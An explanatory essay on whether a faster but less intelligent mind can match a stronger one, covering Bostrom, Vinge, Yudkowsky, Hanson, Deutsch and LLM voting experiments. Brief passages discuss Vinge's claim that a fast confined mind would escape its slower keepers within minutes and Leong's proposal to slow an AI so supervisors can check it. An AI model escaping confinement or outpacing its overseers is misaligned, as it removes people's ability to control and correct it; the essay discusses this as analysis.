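# Can Speed Make Up for Lower Intelligence? The Sped-Up Chimpanzee Argument and Its Tests

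## What it means for a faster mind to match a stronger one

Suppose one mind reasons less well than another but takes many more steps of thought in the same amount of time. If it runs a million times faster than the stronger mind, it fits a million years of thinking into each calendar year. The question is whether the extra thinking lets it do what the stronger mind does. Philosophers and AI researchers have often argued about this through a single example, a chimpanzee with a million years to discover the theory of relativity. The question is more general than the example, and researchers have tested some versions of it.

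The speed-up factor is the number of thinking steps a reasoner completes in the outside time it takes another reasoner, or the same one at its normal pace, to complete one. Factors as large as a million come from comparing brains with computer hardware. Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, notes that neurons fire at a peak of about 200 times a second while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. His standard example of a fast mind is a whole brain emulation, software that reproduces the workings of a human brain closely enough to think as its owner would. At 10,000 times normal speed, such an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work (about 8.8 million hours) in one working day. However, the ratio of chip speed to neuron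 speed is only suggestive, because a chip may need a great many cycles to do the work of one neuron firing.

### Speed, quality and number

The quality of a reasoner's intelligence is what it can work out in a given number of thinking steps, regardless of how quickly it takes them. A pure speed-up doesn't change the sequence of thoughts, so the reasoner makes the same guesses in the same order, overlooks the same things, and finds the answer or gives up sooner. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of machines that design better machines, Chalmers (2010) assumes from the start that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. He adds that machines could go on getting faster without getting cleverer, or the reverse.

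Chalmers stipulates the distinction without arguing for it, but some evidence suggests it is real. Bostrom points out that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than humans. He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes but mostly function normally otherwise. Their problem does not seem to be a lack of time with the tune. He concedes in a note that speed and quality are hard to tell apart in AI systems that are not designed like the brain. A program that searches through more candidate designs each second may look like a better designer. Counting steps separates speed from quality in principle, but in practice someone has to decide what counts as a step.

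Adding more reasoners doesn't always help as much as speeding one up. If one of a thousand keys opens a door, a thousand people can try them all in the time it takes to try one. But if there are a thousand locked rooms in a row, each containing the key to the next, a thousand people get through no sooner than one person would. A person who moves a thousand times faster would finish a thousand times sooner in both cases. The rooms have a high serial depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call such problems "inherently serial" and include mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making among them. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the same distinction between faster thought, which adds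 "serial causal depth", and thought that merely happens in parallel.

Speeding up one mind is usually worth at least as much as adding more minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a post in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, says that a fast enough individual should manage anything a group can. It considers the objection that groups combine people with different knowledge and approaches, and replies that one fast system could take up different approaches at different times. This seems fair, though less so for a system that can't vary its approach.

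### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom divides hypothetical minds far beyond the human level into three kinds. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. He illustrates it with MegaEarth, a planet with present-day communications and a million times the population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such people alive at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", surpassing humans by at least as much as humans surpass elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

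He then distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do as it stands, from its indirect reach, which is what it could achieve by first creating some other kind of mind. All three forms have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. Present-day humanity belongs to the same class, assuming it can eventually create one of them. That assumption matters for weaker minds, because the equivalence does not apply to a creature that could never build a better mind at any speed.

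Bostrom's forms of superintelligence differ in their direct reach, but he thinks there may be no definite ordering, since so much depends on how fast the fast mind is and how clever the clever one is. Other things being equal, he expects speed superintelligence to excel at long sequences of dependent steps and collective superintelligence to excel at work that people can divide up. He calls quality superintelligence "in some vague sense" the most capable, because it could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of the others. For example, he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote in a cork-lined bedroom.

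An office full of hacks, though, is an example of numbers, so it has little bearing on what one hack could write with ten thousand years to revise. Bostrom seems to see this difference, and his case against numbers is firmer than his case against speed. He says that a quality superintelligence "and perhaps" a speed superintelligence could solve problems that would defeat any loosely organised crowd.

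### Four readings of "match"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "match". Suppose two reasoners must add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The stronger one knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 and needs three operations: add one, multiply, and halve. The weaker one can only add the numbers one at a time, which takes n − 1 additions, but it performs a thousand operations a second while the stronger one performs one.

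For n = 1,000, the weaker reasoner finishes in about a second and the stronger in three. For n = 1,000,000, the stronger still takes three seconds, but the weaker takes about 17 minutes. Whether the weaker reasoner has matched the stronger one on the longer sum depends on what matching means. It has if it only needs to reach the same answer eventually, or within an hour. It has not if the deadline is a minute, or if it has to finish first. Many contests are harder for the slower side than a race, because the opponent's moves change the problem while the slower side is still working on it.

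The last reading of "match" is understanding the answer. By that standard, the weaker reasoner arguably fails even on the short sum, where it finished first. It can only explain why the total is 500,500 by repeating the additions. It also can't say what the total is for every n, because even a million years of adding would only give it totals for particular values of n.

A weaker reasoner can also understand an explanation that it might never have found itself. If someone points out that the numbers from 1 to 1,000 form 500 pairs that each add up to 1,001 (1 with 1,000, 2 with 999 and so on), the weaker reasoner might follow perfectly well. This is why checking another mind's work can be easier than doing it.

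People who disagree about whether a faster mind can match a stronger one often mean different things by "match". If it means "eventually, given the right instructions", then a faster mind can, because in principle even an ordinary person with unlimited time and scrap paper could carry out any computation. Bostrom acknowledges this in a note but sets it aside because he is concerned with what a system can achieve with finite memory and in reasonable time.

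### A faster clock, a longer life and a bigger memory

People also confuse thinking faster with thinking for longer. A million years of thought packed into one year may contain the same number of steps as a million years of thought at normal speed. But during the long life, plants grow, experiments finish and other people reply, while the fast thinker gets only one year of such events. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* observed that even a superintelligent drug developer would have to follow patients for years to learn what a drug does to them. A mind running a million times faster would experience a two-year trial as two million years of waiting. The long-lived thinker can get its trial results, but it would finish its million years of thought too late for any deadline that people now alive care about.

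A faster mind does not necessarily have a bigger memory. Bostrom warns that a human-like mind might go mad or fall into a rut over thousands of subjective years, and that once its memory is full it must forget one thing for each new thing it learns. It is unclear how soon that would happen. He cites an estimate that an adult's memory contains about a billion bits. If that takes a 70-year lifetime to accumulate, a mind learning at the same rate for a million years would take in roughly 14 trillion bits. All of this would fit if the brain can hold one bit per synapse, or about 10^15 bits in total. But if its capacity is closer to what an adult has already stored, the mind would forget nearly everything it worked out.

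External memory, meaning paper, files or anything else outside the reasoner that it can write to and read back, would change this a great deal. A thought experiment that gives a thinker a million years should therefore specify whether the thinker also has external memory. It should also specify whether the thinker is alone, since a million copies thinking for one year each have the same total thinking time but could not get through the row of locked rooms any sooner than one copy could.

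### The exchange rate between speed and quality

*Superintelligence 5* notes that there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of an intelligence by a given factor. Unlike "ten times as fast", "ten times as deep" has no clear meaning. One way to measure a gap in quality is by an exchange rate, the factor by which a weaker reasoner must be sped up to equal a stronger one on a stated task. The rate is infinite if no speed-up is enough. Any test of whether speed can make up for lower intelligence should try to estimate this rate.

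In the example of the sums, the exchange rate for finishing at the same moment is (n − 1)/3, which is 333 for the sum to a thousand and about 333,000 for the sum to a million. If the task is to give the general formula, and the weaker reasoner can only add, the rate is infinite. The same two reasoners can therefore have many different exchange rates, so the definition needs to state the task. Kevin Kelly makes a related objection to ranking minds at all on his blog, The Technium, where he argues that there is no scientific evidence for a single scale that would put parrots, dolphins, octopuses and gorillas in order. A mind is weaker or stronger at particular tasks, and two animals might each need a speed-up to match the other on different tasks.

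The rate also depends on what "match" means. If a reasoner only has to succeed eventually, speed makes no difference, because speeding it up doesn't change whether it would ever succeed. Speed matters only when time is limited, whether by a deadline, a rival or a lifespan.

Even where the rate is finite, it may grow quickly with the gap in quality. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a less able programmer whose plan for a project has twice as many steps as necessary, and who takes twice as long over each step, so the project takes four times as long. Suppose, more speculatively, that a twofold penalty recurs at every level of a large undertaking, from the overall strategy down to the smallest subtask. Ten levels would multiply the time by about a thousand and twenty by about a million, so a modest disadvantage at each level could cancel a million-fold speed-up.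 This calculation assumes that the weaker worker can complete every subtask. If it could never complete one indispensable subtask, the rate would be infinite.

Waiting can also make the rate infinite, even if the weaker reasoner isn't missing any ideas. Its total time is W + C/s, where W is the time it spends waiting on the outside world, C is its thinking time at normal speed and s is the speed-up factor. However large s becomes, the total never falls below W. Suppose the weaker researcher needs ten month-long experiments, one after another, to learn what the stronger learns from three. If the stronger finishes the whole project in six months, no speed-up lets the weaker finish as soon, because its experiments alone take ten months. A test that finds a fast reasoner falling short should try to determine whether the cause is waiting or missing ideas, because better laboratories might reduce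 the waiting but would not supply the ideas.

One practical reason for people who work on AI to care about these numbers is that machines may think fast before they think well. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a later post in the same reading group, describes a machine that has low quality but plenty of other resources, which it uses to improve its quality. By the time its quality equals a human's, the machine as a whole has already passed the human level. How much such a machine could accomplish before that point depends on the exchange rate.

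The other reason is that people may have to check the work of machines that reason better than they do. Leong (2024), in *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, proposes running a powerful AI slowly enough for weaker supervisors to keep up with it, much as one might slow Einstein's brain until relativity took him 40 years instead of 10. He leaves open whether this would work. Perhaps a large enough gap in quality defeats any slowdown, or perhaps any mind above some threshold of general intelligence can catch up with any other, given enough time and speed. On the second view, the exchange rate between speed and quality is finite for every pair of minds above the threshold, and humans would be above it. Leong still has to answer the common argument that a chimpanzee could not match a human even with a million years to think.

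## The argument that a sped-up chimpanzee stays a chimpanzee

In 2024 Leong called it a common refrain that chimpanzees would not produce the theory of relativity even in a million years. He didn't name anyone who had made the argument, and in this form it may have no single author. But the idea behind it is at least thirty years old. Earlier writers used different animals and were not always writing about speed.

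### Earlier versions of the argument

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the argument with a dog. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) also responded to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoners would find a way out within years of their own time, and ten of those years would last about five minutes for the masters. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for the advantage of a human-equivalent mind that differs only in speed.

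Vinge wrote that "strong superhumanity" would take more than running a mind faster. He admitted that it was hard to say what it would be like, but he suggested the size of the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He clearly expected readers to answer no, but he gave no argument for that answer.

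Four years later Nick Bostrom asked on a mailing list whether a human brain or a dog's brain would become a superintelligence if it simply ran fast enough. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that "qualitative" intelligence is how good a mind's solutions are, and "quantitative" intelligence is how many problems it works through in a given time. Speeding up a mind increases only its quantitative intelligence. A dog copied into a computer would "remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia".

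Sandberg's distinction is close to the one between quality and speed, but he doesn't specify how long the mind may spend on each problem. Extra time often leads to better solutions, not only more of them. A chess player usually finds a better move in an hour than in a minute, so a player sped up sixtyfold would play better chess in a one-minute game. By Sandberg's definitions, speed alone would have raised the player's qualitative intelligence. Defining quality as how well a mind does in a given number of thinking steps avoids this problem, because the sped-up player takes sixty times as many steps in the same game.

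The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the chimpanzee comparison. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson argued on their blog about how quickly an AI might improve itself, and their posts were later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky wrote there that a chimpanzee cannot do in four years what a human can do in one, even though its brain is about a quarter the size of a human's. This claim is fairly modest, because it rules out only that four chimpanzee years can match one human year and leaves open whether a much larger number would be enough.

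The million years appear in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), where an imaginary objector responds to Yudkowsky's point that humans owe much of their success to their numbers and their ability to communicate. The objector insists that individual brains matter too. Even if brain implants let chimpanzees pass skills directly to one another, the objector says, they would probably never understand linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices), "even in a million years". These chimpanzees pool their knowledge but think at normal speed. The version Leong heard seems to combine them with Vinge's fast dog.

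### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. Discovering relativity requires certain representations (ways of holding an idea in mind so that one can reason with it), and a chimpanzee cannot form them.
2. Speeding up a mind changes how fast it moves through its possible thoughts. It does not change which thoughts are possible for it.
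3. Therefore, no speed-up factor would enable a chimpanzee to discover relativity.

To reach a conclusion about AI, the argument needs another premise:

4. A superhuman AI could make some discoveries that require representations humans cannot form.
5. Therefore, no speed-up factor would enable humans to make those discoveries.

On this argument, no amount of extra speed would let a chimpanzee match a physicist at discovering relativity, or let a human match a superhuman AI at some other tasks. Someone could consistently accept the conclusion about chimpanzees and reject the one about humans.

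Yudkowsky gives the number thirty-seven as an example of a concept that chimpanzees cannot represent at all. But a newborn baby lacks the concept too, and even adults don't recognise thirty-seven pebbles at a glance. They count them, using a procedure and a set of words that someone taught them. Lacking the concept therefore doesn't show that a chimpanzee could never acquire it. The argument works only if no amount of experience would give a chimpanzee the representations that physics requires, and only studies of real chimpanzees can show whether that is so.

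A fair comparison should also account for the earlier generations' work that Einstein built on. A human who grew up without language or teachers might not discover relativity in a million years either. If the chimpanzee has to start from nothing, we would learn little from its failure about how its brain differs from a human's.

### Does speed leave the possible thoughts unchanged?

Suppose R(y) is what a mind has worked out after y years of its own thinking. If the mind runs s times faster, it has worked out R(st) after t calendar years. The speed-up compresses the curve into less calendar time but doesn't raise its ceiling. The dispute is therefore about whether a chimpanzee's curve levels off below relativity, in which case no value of s is enough, or keeps rising past that level, however slowly, in which case some value of s is enough.

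The curve must level off for a mind that neither learns nor writes anything down. A very simple mind with 20 bits of working memory, no other storage and no outside input has 2^20 possible states, or about a million. If each state determines the next, the mind must return to an earlier state within about a million steps and then repeat the same loop forever. At one step per second, this takes at most about twelve days. If the mind runs a million times faster, it enters the loop within about a second.

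Vinge similarly thought that a human mind that stayed at the same capacity would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person", and that only a growing mind could go on indefinitely. But the proof from counting states doesn't show this for a brain, because a billion bits of memory allow 2^1,000,000,000 states, and a brain of that size need not repeat itself exactly in any period worth considering. A chimpanzee could go on having new thoughts about fruit and rivals for millions of years without getting any closer to physics. If that is true, the reason would be how chimpanzees think rather than the size of their memory.

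Learning makes the second premise doubtful, because what a mind has already thought affects what it can think next. A first-year mathematics student cannot follow a research paper that they may be able to write ten years later. A faster mind would complete those ten years of learning sooner, so speed can change which thoughts are possible before a deadline.

Writing helps too. The weak reasoner from earlier can only add whole numbers one at a time, so it never finds the general formula for the sum from 1 to n. If it could keep notes, it could write down the totals for n = 1 to 5, which are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and add each total to itself to get 2, 6, 12, 20 and 30. These are 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4, 4 × 5 and 5 × 6. Multiplication is repeated addition, so the reasoner would have everything it needs to guess that the sum is n(n + 1)/2. The exchange rate for guessing the formula would fall from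 infinite to finite.

However, the reasoner still has to look for a pattern and recognise it. Otherwise, more paper only gives it a longer list of totals. Dogs and chimpanzees learn, but nobody concludes from this that they would eventually learn physics. The second premise therefore holds for a fixed mind, but for one that learns and takes notes, it depends on whether there is a limit to what that mind can learn. Yudkowsky adds the complication that someone could follow written instructions for simulating a cleverer mind without understanding its ideas.

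Thoughts that are impossible for a mind also differ from thoughts that are merely very unlikely. A chimpanzee hitting keys at random on a typewriter with 26 letters and a space bar could type "e equals mc squared". The phrase has 19 characters, so each attempt has a one in 27^19 chance of success, or about 1 in 1.6 × 10^27. At one attempt every ten seconds, sped up a million-fold, the expected wait is about 500 trillion years. The exchange rate for typing the phrase is therefore finite, strictly speaking, though this doesn't help the chimpanzee much, since it couldn't tell which page had the phrase. But the example suggests that "no speed-up factor" often means "no speed-up factor that anyone could ever achieve", a weaker claim that is enough for practical purposes.

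A million years may also be long enough for a species to change. Vinge describes natural selection as solving problems by trying things out in the world, whereas people can try them out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expects machines that run such simulations faster still to differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. On this account, some of the difference between animals and people is a difference in speed. Natural selection has no representations of anything, yet given enough time it turned apes into people who can do physics. It did so by changing their brains, and the thought experiment has to exclude such changes if it is to be about what a chimpanzee's brain can do.

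### From chimpanzees to superhuman AI

Even if a sped-up chimpanzee would never discover relativity, that alone doesn't show that a sped-up human would fall short of an AI in the same way. There must also be a reason to expect a second gap of the same kind, and Yudkowsky has suggested several.

In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argues that humans are probably close to the lowest level of intelligence that can produce a technological civilisation. If a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough, a less intelligent species would have built the first civilisation. In his 2013 paper he accepts that our ancestors crossed some thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way over one, rather than 10% or 0.03%. He is "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds are behind us.

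These are good reasons to think that minds could be much better than ours, but weaker reasons to think that such minds would have ideas we could never form. A mind could far surpass humans by remembering more and making fewer mistakes, yet have only ideas that people could eventually reach. For example, Yudkowsky lists our inability to carry out very long chains of reasoning without error as a human shortcoming. A person with enough time, paper and patience for checking could partly make up for that.

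The ability to rewrite one's own source code is a more promising candidate for a second gap. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that could use this ability to give itself suitable new representations for almost any solvable problem. Humans do something similar when they invent a notation such as algebra, but they can't redesign the brain that uses it.

He also observes that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, and that some probably cannot. If such gaps exist between people whose brains are nearly the same, larger gaps between people and machines would hardly be surprising. But people who fail at linear algebra have usually had only a few months or years of teaching, and nobody knows how many would still fail after a thousand years.

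Yudkowsky also gives the opposing case. Humans may have done so much better than chimpanzees mainly because they were numerous, shared what they knew, and had crossed a single threshold of abstraction that let some of them learn linear algebra. If there are no more such thresholds, bigger or better brains won't produce another leap of the same size. In support of this, all the future technologies people can now imagine seem to be within human understanding. He replies that this is not strong evidence. One reason to agree is that people are unlikely to imagine a technology whose principles they couldn't grasp. He concedes, though, that the historical record can hardly confirm or refute claims about such thresholds. The fourth premise is therefore a guess, though not an unreasonable one.

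### More minds, faster minds and better minds

Speed still matters. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky informally ranks the ways of adding to the world's thinking power. Adding more minds helps least, making them faster helps more, and making them bigger or redesigning them helps most. He is surest about the value of a better design. In 2013 he wrote that he knew "relatively little" about the returns on size, so the place of bigger brains in the ranking is uncertain. He also gives no figures, so the ranking doesn't show whether a small improvement in design is worth more than a million-fold speed-up.

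He puts speed above numbers mainly because discoveries build on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone else had discovered electricity and passed on the news. Ten thousand researchers working for one year put in as much labour as a hundred working for a hundred years, but he thinks the ten thousand would achieve less, because few of them could start from the others' results.

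Yudkowsky uses rough figures to show how much serial depth computers offer. Neurons fire around a hundred times a second, so anything the brain does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, however many neurons take part. If people had talked without a break for the last 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about 10^12 remarks long. An ordinary processor in 2013 could carry out about 10^14 operations in sequence in a day. He acknowledges that an operation is much simpler than a remark.

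Speed is also more flexible than numbers. A fast processor with enough memory can imitate many slow ones by doing their tasks in turn, but slow processors can't divide up a problem like the row of locked rooms. Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to researchers running as software. Chips a hundred times faster could run the same researchers at a hundred times the speed, a hundred times as many researchers at the old speed, or some mixture. Since people could choose whichever option worked best, the faster chips must be at least as useful as a hundredfold speed-up.

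Yudkowsky's evidence that large groups do badly is less convincing. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, of whom about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves. But the team played far better than its best members could have alone, and Yudkowsky notes that Kasparov was reading its online discussions during the game, which weakens the evidence considerably. Yudkowsky also has the impression that science has not sped up much despite the huge growth in the number of scientists. But he suspects this is largely because of bureaucracy, which need not affect other kinds of minds.

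His case that design matters more than speed rests mostly on the comparison with chimpanzees. Four chimpanzees do not equal one human, and he thinks the difference is almost certainly in how the brain works and not just in its size. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to make it human, evolution would probably have taken much less time.

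Yudkowsky therefore does not think sped-up humans are the important case. When Hanson described an economy of whole brain emulations, Yudkowsky commented that it was "just more of the same but faster", not the intelligence explosion he had in mind. Yet he also calculated how much speed alone might do. Suppose chip designers are emulations running on the chips they design, and they double the speed of the chips every 18 months of their own time. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the next nine, and the one after that four and a half. If y is the designers' own elapsed time and t is calendar time, then in suitable units dy/dt = e^y. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at the finite time C.

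Physical limits would stop this long before then, and Yudkowsky calls the scenario unrealistic. It also depends on the designers always finding another improvement. If their research stalled for ten years of their own time, faster chips would get them through those years sooner but would not give them the idea they needed. Faster chips would make no difference to designers who could never improve a chip, such as chimpanzees.

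Yudkowsky complained that the minds in Hanson's economic models were cheap and numerous but not "even any faster, let alone smarter". Hanson replied that economists have to leave out almost everything to get models they can solve, and that the question is which omissions would mislead most. Leaving speed out of a model does not mean thinking it unimportant. He added that his single figure for the quantity of labour implicitly included how fast each worker thinks, along with the number of workers, their hours and their training. This is a fair defence of simple models in general, but if research depends on long chains of discoveries, a model that treats a hundredfold speed-up like a hundredfold increase in staff will underestimate the speed-up's effect. Hanson did allow that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed separately.

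Hanson disagreed more deeply about the value of a better design. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he predicts that future superintelligences will get their abilities mainly from vast amounts of knowledge and computation, and he gives new designs only a little of the credit for recent successes in AI. He cites Doug Lenat, who concluded from his work on Eurisko, an early AI program, that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since the more a mind knows, the faster it can learn. If Hanson is right, much of the gap between humans and a superhuman AI would consist of things humans could learn, and a large enough speed-up might give them time to learn them.

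## The reply that any general reasoner can get there in time

On Hanson's view, people might catch up with a superhuman AI by learning what it knows. A bolder reply to the chimpanzee argument relies on a result in the theory of computation rather than on how much people can learn. The result is that a very simple machine can carry out any calculation another computer can, given the right instructions and enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can do whatever the simple machine does. So if a greater mind is a kind of computer, a person who worked fast enough could carry out its program by hand and get the same answers just as soon.

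### Carrying out a program by hand

The mathematician Alan Turing described the simple machine in 1936. It follows a table of instructions, as New World Encyclopedia's *Alan Turing* explains. It has a paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a limited number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a state to enter next.

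For example, a table for adding one to a binary number needs only one working state. A person following it starts at the right-hand end. If the square contains a 1, they replace it with a 0 and move one square left. If it contains a 0 or is blank, they write a 1 and stop. Applied to 1011 (eleven), these rules produce 1100 (twelve). Someone who had never heard of binary numbers could follow them perfectly.

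Turing also showed that a single machine can simulate all the others. Another machine's table is written in code on the universal machine's tape, and the universal machine looks up each rule and applies it to the rest of the tape. Neary and Woods published a small universal machine in 2009 with 15 states and two symbols, so its table has no more than 30 entries. Universality is the ability to carry out any computation, given enough time, memory and the right instructions. A person who can look up 30 entries has this ability, as long as they have enough paper and are willing to continue.

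*Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), the mailing-list post that Sandberg was answering, applied this to intelligence. Bostrom assumed that the physicist Roger Penrose was wrong and that a Turing machine could compute whatever a brain does. The same would go for any finite superintelligence. A sped-up person with enough scrap paper therefore "could be a superintelligence, provided she run an appropriate program". Bostrom admitted that nobody knew whether the program would be short enough to memorise. He guessed that it would be, but if not, she could read it from the paper. He set aside the possibility that the universe has too little matter for all the paper.

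### Twenty poodles

Bostrom thought the same method would work with dogs. He proposed training twenty poodles for a few months to perform the basic operations of a Turing machine. Coloured lights would give each dog its input, and the dog would answer by pushing with a paw. He would then copy the dogs' brains into software and run them on a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. The software would show the copies a virtual tape by stimulating their optic nerves, and read their answers from their motor nerves. The copies would only have to run back and forth along the tape, doing one simple thing at a time. They wouldn't have to remember the program, because the instructions would be written along one side of the tape.

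The recipe needs twenty dogs because any one of them will eventually get bored and make mistakes. They are unlikely to get bored at the same moment, so the system takes the majority answer and gives a virtual electric shock to any dog that disagrees. The program on the tape is either a general algorithm for intelligence or a state-by-state simulation of a human genius's brain. Bostrom promised that the system would produce "amazing feats of genius".

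Sandberg replied that the dogs in this system are no more intelligent than neurons are, and that the intelligence "resides on a higher level". He also joked about the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules, so well that people outside think he speaks Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Sandberg's answer about the dogs is the same as a standard reply to Searle, which is that the whole system, including the rules, understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

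This leaves Bostrom and Sandberg with little to disagree about, since the dog house would do what a genius does while each dog in it would still have only a dog's intelligence. That intelligence hardly matters, because any reliable switch could replace the dogs. The Jupiter brain could also run the genius program directly, much faster than by simulating dogs that simulate it. The recipe suggests that the program makes up for what a dog lacks, and that speed only makes the program quick enough to be useful.

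### Bored dogs and majority votes

The voting step matters for people too, because nobody could copy symbols for a million years without making mistakes. Suppose each dog gets one step in ten wrong, independently of the others. Then at least ten of the twenty will be wrong on about seven steps in every million. That error rate is far lower than a single dog's, but a long program would still fail.

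A better rule is to keep collecting votes until one answer leads by a fixed margin. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), using a language model, an AI system trained to predict text. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They told GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead. They also threw out responses that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. The system made every move correctly.

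If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If a dog is right nine times in ten, requiring a lead of eight votes at each step gives a 98% chance of getting through a million steps without an error. A lead of 14 gives a 96% chance of getting through a trillion. High reliability therefore takes surprisingly few votes, as long as the dogs' mistakes are random.

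Voting across repeated attempts can correct random errors, and a reasoner's errors are sometimes random. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test in which language models were given an explicit algorithm for a ten-disk puzzle with scrambled labels. Their accuracy fell with the number of moves about as it would if small random errors were accumulating. But voting makes things worse when most voters share the same mistake. If each vote is right 40% of the time, the other votes all go to the same wrong answer, and voting continues until one answer leads by eight, the right answer wins less than 4% of the time.

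Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces have to change places. With 13 pieces on each side, it takes only 195 moves. The model o4-mini had the strategy but was wrong more than half the time on a few hard steps, and with voting it never completed the puzzle. When they had it predict eight moves ahead wherever its first answers disagreed, and combined overlapping predictions, it succeeded 76% of the time. The hard steps also differed between models, so a group of different models would probably do better than twenty copies of one.

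### Egan and Deutsch on what people can understand

Bostrom's argument is about what a fast person could produce. Some writers go further and say that people could also understand anything a greater mind understands. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan included this idea in his novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) as a "General Intelligence Theorem". As Yudkowsky describes it, a mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. In the novel's future, human-level minds run on fast computers, but there are no superintelligences because there is no higher level to reach.

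The theorem is fictional, but Egan thinks something like it is probably true. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he points out that if he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks, his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time. He suspects that minds are similar. Aliens with a billion-year head start might think faster and know more, but he believes that people with "enough patience, and a very large notebook" could understand whatever the aliens had to say. This leaves open whether people could find the same explanations unaided.

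In the third chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes the more ambitious claim that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. He is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If people could not understand something even with unlimited help of this kind, he thinks it would have no explanation at all, and believing in it would be like believing in the supernatural.

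This is convincing about speed and memory, but the other half of the argument needs more support. A chimpanzee can't explain quantum theory, and nobody thinks this makes quantum theory supernatural. Likewise, something could be beyond people and still have an explanation that other minds can grasp. Deutsch needs a reason to think that no mind could understand things we can't, as we understand things chimpanzees can't. In the essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) he argues, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that all thinkers, human or artificial, create explanations in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. If so, there is one threshold, between minds that do this and minds that don't. But two minds that both do this could still differ enormously in which guesses ever occur to them.

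Deutsch does not think chimpanzees would discover relativity. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he says that animals act on very sophisticated programs that their genes supply, and that they don't create explanations. But he thinks someone could turn an ape into a person by transferring a program from a human mind, through intricate changes to the ape's neurons. He guesses that an ape's smaller memory would be enough. So he can agree that speed alone wouldn't let a chimpanzee create explanations, because it doesn't add the missing program, and still deny that humans lack any such program.

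To test this, Patel asks whether the American adults who scored at the lowest level of literacy in one survey, over a fifth of the total, could have invented the theory of quantum computing. People at that level cannot do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch says that all but those with brain damage could come to understand the theory if they acquired the right knowledge and culture and wanted to enough, as migrants learn languages they never expected to speak. Patel answers that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which points to the brain rather than culture. Deutsch suggests that some unknown feature of how people treat children might explain the similarity. That is possible, but if an unknown influence can always explain a failure to understand, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim that people are universal explainers.

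### Who supplies the program?

People, not the poodles, invented the Turing machine, wrote the program and decided what to use it for. A chimpanzee alone with a million years and a stack of paper would have no program to follow, so being able in principle to follow one would not help it. The quality of the program also makes a great difference. A commenter on *Interview with Greg Egan* notes that the chess program Rybka played about 400 rating points better than Chessmaster on the same machine. With that lead, Rybka would be expected to score about 91% in games against Chessmaster.

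Humans are in a better position than poodles because they invented universal machines and can write their own programs, including some that surpass them, as in chess. Someone who didn't know how to write a program for a task could also try every possible program, starting with the shortest and running each for a few steps at a time so that a program that never finishes doesn't block the others. This search would eventually reach a suitable program, if one exists.

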